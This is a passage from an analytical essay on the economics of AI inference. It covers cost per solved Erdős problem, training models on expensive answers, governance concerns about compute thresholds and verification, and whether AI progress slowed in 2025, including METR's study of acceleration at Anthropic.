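| Same run, actual limit of about $550 | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |
| Cheapest success on each problem | $1,586 | 5 | $317 |

The last row excludes every failed attempt. Only someone who already knew which problems Astra could solve, and on which attempts, could have gotten the five solutions for $1,586. The 14 successful attempts together cost about $4,600, or roughly 2% of the total.

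A careful buyer would probably pay less than $44,000 per problem, because Epoch AI solved one of the problems six times and another four times while experimenting with different setups. The further attempts therefore show that spending more can find more solutions, but they don't give a reliable cost per additional solution.

Astra's chance of success also varied widely from problem to problem. It solved two problems on every attempt and two others on one attempt in three, but it failed all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, or about three attempts at each. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so it may be able to solve a few of the 56.

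AI companies' announcements often resemble the last row of the table. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, or about $200 per solution, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Adamczewski and Bloom call such results "a numerator without a denominator".

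Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's much larger release in October covered 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372. Leech et al. estimate, very roughly, that the inference for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failures cost about as much as successes, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000, counting failed attempts.

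Google DeepMind's figures imply a similar cost per solution. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that DeepMind's proof-writing system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. If it spent $300 on each problem it tried, that comes to about $12,000 per solution. The three sets of problems differ in difficulty, so the agreement may be partly coincidental. DeepMind later found that a much simpler system, which gave a language model only Lean's error messages, could also prove all nine results but cost more on the hardest ones, so extra inference had replaced some specialised engineering.

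These prices may soon be out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. Having to write everything in Lean may also have held Astra back. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

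Reuse doesn't necessarily help the company that pays for the inference. Anyone can use a published proof for free, so the company may earn little from it beyond publicity. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Erdős offered $500 for a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Ord could be right that companies will struggle to recover their inference costs, even when the answers are worth far more to the world than they cost.

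Mathematicians also have to understand a proof before they can build on it. The $405 disproof settled a 1931 question that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It asks how small the largest member of a set of *n* whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) have this property, and Erdős conjectured that no other set's largest member could be smaller by more than a constant factor. Astra showed that it can be smaller by any factor. Bloom then reworked the argument in terms of lattices, which he found more natural, and the $405 does not include his time.

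### Answers that improve the next model

An expensive answer can also be useful as training data. A developer has a model use a lot of compute on many problems, checks the results and keeps the good ones. The developer then trains the model to produce answers of that quality with much less computation. If this succeeds, customers get some of the benefit of the long computation without paying to repeat it.

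In his October 2025 governance report, Ord separates inference at deployment, which serves a customer's request, from inference during training. His objection about running costs applies to inference at deployment. A company pays for inference during training only once, he told 80,000 Hours, even if it then has ten times as many users. RL training already relies partly on inference, since the model has to attempt each problem before the developer can reward it. Ord also cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3.

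A company can quickly recover the cost of generating training data. Suppose it wants a million correct solutions, and each one takes ten attempts at 50 cents each. The data costs $5 million. If a model trained on it can skip reasoning that used to cost 10 cents per answer, the company recovers this after 50 million answers. If the model can skip only half of that reasoning, the company needs 100 million answers, which a service with 5 billion queries a month would handle in about 14 hours. Even after adding the cost of the training run, the main uncertainty is how much of the improvement the new model keeps.

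One way to measure this is to compare three scores:

share kept = (score after training − original score) / (score with heavy inference − original score)

Suppose a model scores 40% with short answers and 80% with heavy inference. If training it on the heavy-inference results raises its short-answer score to 60%, it keeps half the gain without the extra compute. The other half still requires heavy inference for every answer.

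The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go. Its neural network started with random weights. In each training cycle, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using the network thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, which made the next round of searching stronger. Ord calculates that DeepMind repeated this cycle about 1,160 times over 40 days.

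With search, the final program had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the network reached 3,055, which is professional strength. The network started with no knowledge of Go, so all of that strength came from training, which had absorbed much of what search could do. Search during play still added 2,130 points. On the standard Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search.

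For language models, the evidence is less direct. GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens than o4-mini to reach the same FrontierMath score. Training on earlier answers should produce this kind of reduction, but OpenAI changed many things between those models, so the comparison can't show how much of it came from that training. Separating the causes would require the three scores above for a single model.

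In the interview, Ord put the chance that AlphaGo Zero's full cycle would work for language models at perhaps 10%, though he thought something similar had a substantial chance of working. The improvement might stop after the first round instead of the thousandth, or each round might need a larger model, which would partly reverse the reduction in compute per answer. He wrote in his report that nobody had yet seen an AI company use the method successfully on language models.

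The method also needs a way to recognise good answers. A game of Go has a winner, and a computer can check a proof in Lean or run a program against tests. Ord's example of a harder case is persuading a regulator by email, since a company can't send 10,000 versions and see which ones work. For essays, he suggests generating many, editing them heavily, and having a model pick the most original and accurate. That is possible, but the model's errors in judging would enter the training data.

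Published proofs may end up in training data. Epoch AI treats this as contamination, because a future model might solve one of the 68 problems by reproducing a proof from its training data. It plans to compare such models only on problems that were still unsolved when their training data ended. For a mathematician who needs the result, though, a reproduced proof is just as useful and takes less compute.

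### When once is enough to do harm

A company deciding what to sell cares about the average cost of an answer, but someone assessing danger has to consider the most that a determined, well-funded user could get from a model. Astra needs about $10,000 for an Erdős problem. That would be an absurd amount to spend on a homework question, but a government or a large criminal group could easily afford it.

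This is why Ord warns about training-compute thresholds. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a California law sets one at 10²⁶. A user who wants a model below a threshold to perform like one above it needs extra inference compute only for the few tasks that matter.

Such use would also be hard to notice. Ord pointed out in the interview that a single request with a million times the normal inference uses as much compute as a million ordinary requests. If an ordinary request costs one cent, the large one costs $10,000. On a service with 5 billion requests a month, it would add 0.02% to the month's total compute.

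Ord has become somewhat more cautious about the consequences. In the February version of his argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he expected rapid growth in inference to make open-weight models less important. In the October version, he wrote that it would "somewhat lower" their importance. In the interview he doubted that anyone could fix training-compute thresholds, but by October he was arguing against abandoning them, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training and extra inference eventually stops helping.

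He recommends that regulators also test what models can do with large inference budgets. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has raised the number of tokens it allows agents in its cyber tests. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher when they can use far more tokens than tests normally allow, so a test with an ordinary limit could miss capabilities that an attacker would be willing to pay for.

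A single answer can also affect the most people in cybersecurity. Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens when it used Claude to find weaknesses in cryptography. A flaw in a widely used encryption method affects everyone who relies on it, so the cost of finding it is tiny per person affected, whether the finder fixes the flaw or exploits it.

High prices could also give governments some warning. Ord imagines a superhuman system that costs $1 million an hour to run. Almost nobody could use it for work, but a six-hour demonstration at the United Nations would cost $6 million and could show policymakers what was coming. The amount of warning would depend on how fast the price then fell, and Ord cautions that it might stop falling while the system was still too expensive for most tasks.

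### When nobody can tell which answer is right

All of this assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. Repeated attempts are worth little without a reliable checker, and checking can cost more than the inference. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempts at ten research problems, where the correctness of an answer was "hard to establish without expert review". Adamczewski and Bloom report that 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions in the second round of that challenge, with two or three experts reviewing each one. The organisers would have to repeat that work for every new system.

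Suppose a model generates a proof for $50, and two experts each spend ten hours checking it at $100 an hour. Checking then costs $2,000 per proof. If one proof in ten is correct, finding a correct one takes, on average, $20,000 of expert time and $500 of inference, so cheaper tokens would hardly change the total.

Lean removes most of this work, but Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the statements proved in Lean matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

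The same difficulty in checking answers limits some kinds of misuse. A hacker can see whether an attack has worked, so a thousand attempts may be worth paying for. Someone who wants instructions for a biological weapon has no quick test, so a thousand answers with only one correct would be much less useful. Ord's concern about extra inference is therefore better founded for computer attacks than for biological weapons, unless the model can reliably identify its own correct answers.

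### When few people can pay

A very expensive capability may have little effect on everyday life, even though it is a technical advance. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a system doing human-level work for 10 cents an hour would have massive effects, while one costing $10,000 an hour might change very little at first.

Using more compute for each answer would also give some people much better AI than others. Ord recalls Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. AI was similar for a while, because $20 a month bought access to the best system in the world. OpenAI ended that when it added a tier at ten times the price. Whether companies keep adding such tiers depends on how many customers move up. If a fifth of them pay ten times as much, each new tier brings in twice the revenue of the one below, but if only a twentieth do, it brings in half as much.

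In mathematics, AI use has spread quickly despite the cost of solving the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution, so a lot of the use was probably for cheaper help. Some of the increase may be because authors have become more willing to disclose AI use.

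Ord worries most about access that isn't for sale. A company could use a million times the usual inference compute on a problem of its own, or its government could ask it to, and nobody outside would know what the model could do. OpenAI found its ten August results with an internal version of Astra before customers could buy the model, which was on sale by September.

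## How did counting cost change the reading of the 2025 slowdown?

During 2025, many journalists and researchers concluded that AI progress was slowing, although record scores kept rising. Ord's work on running costs could explain both, since companies may have been getting higher scores by spending more on each answer. Whether he was right matters for forecasts, because companies can't keep multiplying what they spend per answer, but they might keep finding better methods.

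### Why people thought progress had slowed

Doubts about progress began with pretraining. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and ended developers' access to it within five months.

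GPT-5 followed in August 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport raised the possibility in *The New Yorker* that AI might not get much better. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (December 2025) describes the year's debate as preoccupied with a possible slowdown.

GPT-5 was a poor test of whether larger training runs still worked, because it probably didn't use one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains had come largely without larger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% since January.

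### What the scores showed

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark. Globaia, a site that charts AI data, explains that the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before.

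A later edition of Epoch AI's index has these scores:

| Date | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The best score rose by 12.4 points between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out almost exactly a year apart. Models that don't reason before answering had improved by about 6 points a year. On this measure, progress in 2025 was about twice as fast as in the earlier period, though no jump that year was as sudden as the one from o1, which raised the record by 6 points in three months.

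How much better GPT-5 seemed depended on which model a person had used before. It scored 3 points above o3 but 21 above GPT-4o. Even people who moved from GPT-4o didn't always get the full benefit, because GPT-5's automatic router sent some questions to a version that reasoned less. According to Transformer, people also missed the gains because earlier models could already answer the average ChatGPT user's questions, while the largest improvements were in coding agents, which most people never use.

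On the index, GPT-4.5 also looks less like a failure. Ord estimates that OpenAI used about 10 times the usual pretraining compute for it, while each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied compute by about 100. In an earlier edition of the index that covers older models, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3) scores 104.6, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2. The gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4 was about 10.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and GPT-4.5 gained 11.4 over GPT-4. Both gains include improvements in method, and InstructGPT's score is very uncertain, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the return to pretraining had collapsed. GPT-4.5 looked disappointing largely because o1, released two months earlier after a far smaller increase in training compute, scored 5 points higher.

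Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the acceleration was real. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checks how well each predicts the following months. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and a combined index of mathematics tests. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest.

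The exception was WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Its scores rose along a single straight line, as one would expect if the acceleration elsewhere came from using more resources on each problem. However, the test limits attempts and tools but not the cost of reasoning, and Epoch AI has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have aimed their RL training at this kind of task. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where RL training works best.

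### Ord's account

Ord accepted that scores were rising. In October 2025, he argued that pretraining had stalled and that scaling RL would soon require much more compute, so AI companies could get further gains from compute mainly by using more of it on each answer. He wrote that they may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

He compares RL training with pretraining, where compute increased 100-fold for each new GPT generation. At his exchange rate, matching the gain from one such increase takes 1,000 times as much inference compute. He estimates that RL training needs twice as many tenfold increases, six instead of three, so it takes a million times as much compute. He estimated that companies had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they started from so little. The next millionfold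 increase would multiply the total cost by a million. xAI, which trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, would need a million data centres of that size.

The factor of a million depends on two uncertain numbers. If 225 times the inference compute can replace 100 times the training compute, as Jones's Hex results imply, the factor falls to about 50,000. If better methods made RL training as efficient as inference scaling, the factor would fall to 1,000. Even a thousandfold increase is very expensive once RL takes up half the training budget, so Ord's conclusion that cheap RL scaling would end doesn't depend on the exact figure.

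Early in 2026, he told a reader that he expected "a bit of slowdown" that year, though not necessarily much, and more from 2027. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising anyway, because a test that ignores cost won't show that companies are paying more for each gain. That is reasonable, but it also means rising scores alone can't prove him wrong.

Bengio and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the lack of larger training runs. They reasoned that if developers could improve models this much without larger runs, there were probably clever techniques left to find, and progress was more likely to continue than to plateau. Ord's estimates concern the returns to familiar ways of using more compute, so they can't rule out a new technique, and he acknowledged that one might appear.

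### How quickly cheaper models caught up

Denain's reply to Ord implies that progress still occurs when cost is counted, but later, because prices fall quickly. At the price declines that Gundlach and colleagues measured, an answer that costs $10 today would cost $1 in 12 to 17 months, even if nobody spent more on the best models.

If that is right, models from developers' cheaper lines should match the leading models of a year or two before. On the index, they have done so sooner:

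| Leading model | Score | First model from a cheaper line to match it | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | o4-mini (April 2025) | 146.4 | 4 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 151.7 | 4 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 156.2 | 7 months |

These delays suggest that the gains of 2025 did not permanently depend on high spending. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, came within 3 points of o1 a month after o1's release.

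A cheaper line of models can still be expensive to use, because a small model with low token prices can write very long answers and developers sometimes raise a line's prices when they update it. Small models' strong results on standard tests may also make the delays look shorter than they are for customers.

Whether the delay is growing matters more for the pace of progress than how long it is. If cheaper models always trail the best ones by six months, their customers get progress at the same rate, six months later, but if the delay grows each year, those customers fall further behind. Three examples are too few to show whether it is growing.

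### Did progress slow in 2026?

The small slowdown that Ord expected in 2026 had not appeared in the index by June. The best score rose by 7.4 points in the six months from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5, a rate of 15 points a year, compared with 12.4 points in 2025. The difference could easily be noise, because each score is uncertain by about 3 points. Epoch AI's best-fit line since the first reasoning models rises by 14 points a year.

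By November, according to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174. That would be a gain of more than 11 points in five months, but Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, so scores from different editions can differ by a few points. Globaia leaves open whether the November jump was a one-off.

Ord also doubted that customers would pay for much more compute, and revenue figures are relevant to that doubt. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. Customers were willing to spend much more on AI, but the figures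 don't show whether they were paying more for each answer or asking for more answers, or whether the extra compute was profitable.

There were also signs that pretraining was growing again. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend on its own version of the index. Its price was about five times that of Anthropic's Opus models, so outside analysts inferred that it was much larger. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research and kept the details secret. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump, lists increased training compute as another likely cause. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, was only 1 point above the old trend. If Mythos was ahead because of its size, pretraining still worked, but customers had to pay for the larger model with every answer.

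### METR's study of Anthropic

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether progress there had sped up. It had data on training and compute, scores for unreleased models and about 15 interviews with staff. In its report, published on 5 November, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The rate rose from about 15 points a year on Anthropic's index to about 29.

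METR also judged from all its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute may still have been growing, but its growth had not sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR roughly guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's own use of AI in research.

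This finding is compatible with Ord's estimates of the returns to compute. If AI assistants help researchers find better methods faster, progress can speed up even while each tenfold increase in RL training adds little. But Ord had expected weaker returns to compute to slow overall progress slightly in 2026, and METR found that progress sped up at the company it studied.

Some of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Epoch AI's public scores show how this could happen. In August 2025, Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 144.4, while GPT-5 scored 150. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5. Anthropic gained 18 points in those ten months while the overall record rose by 12.5, so nearly a third of Anthropic's gain closed the gap with OpenAI.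 METR noted that 1.4 could be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests in the index.

Outsiders can check little of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic invited the study as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. It also warned that the index measures tasks with easily checked answers and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could exaggerate the acceleration.

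### Did progress at a fixed cost speed up?

Neither Epoch AI's trends nor the 1.9 figure adjusts for cost, so a developer could raise its scores on either by spending more on each answer. The available estimates of progress at fixed cost don't go back far enough to show whether that progress accelerated in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues' price records begin in April 2024, the month to which Epoch AI dates the acceleration. A reanalysis of METR's runs, with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, still found time horizons doubling about every three months. But that cap rises with task length, so the reanalysis tests whether agents became more expensive relative to people, not how much they can do for a fixed amount of money.

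Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that progress at a fixed budget is 36% to 68% as fast as progress at the frontier. If the frontier improves by 14 points a year, progress at a fixed budget is roughly 5 to 9.5 points. Earlier models that didn't reason improved by 6 points a year before any adjustment for cost, and their prices were often falling. For example, OpenAI charged much less for GPT-4o than for GPT-4. Customers with a fixed budget may therefore have seen some acceleration or none. The percentages come from three tests and may not apply to the whole index.

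The answer would also depend on the budget. In 2023, a customer willing to pay $10 per question had few good ways to spend it, because chat models gained little from extra compute on most tasks. Reasoning models gave that customer a sudden improvement, while someone who could pay only a tenth of a cent had to wait for the price to fall. A fair test would find the best score available at several budgets for each date since 2023, counting the full cost of each answer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR had access to Anthropic's data on inference efficiency and on what agents spent on sample tasks. The test needs this kind of data, but Anthropic's would cover only one company.

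Until someone does this, it remains unclear how much of the acceleration came from better methods rather than higher spending. If most of it came from spending, progress should slow when customers or investors stop paying more, whereas progress from better methods could continue on a flat budget.

### Who changed their minds

Ord became less impressed by o3 when ARC Prize raised its estimate of the model's cost, and by October 2025 he had concluded that the poor returns to RL training implied longer timelines for advanced AI. Denain accepted part of Ord's analysis but still expected costs to fall quickly, and Greenblatt was not persuaded.

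METR's study of Anthropic changed more forecasts, although it was about the speed of progress, not its cost. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its estimates within a week, and all six authors now expect an AI in 2027 that can match the best human AI researchers. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of progress this fast below 4%.

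Scheme pointed out that a one-time jump fits METR's data just as well as a self-reinforcing acceleration does. If the jump came from one larger training run and the real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times, Scheme expects superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.
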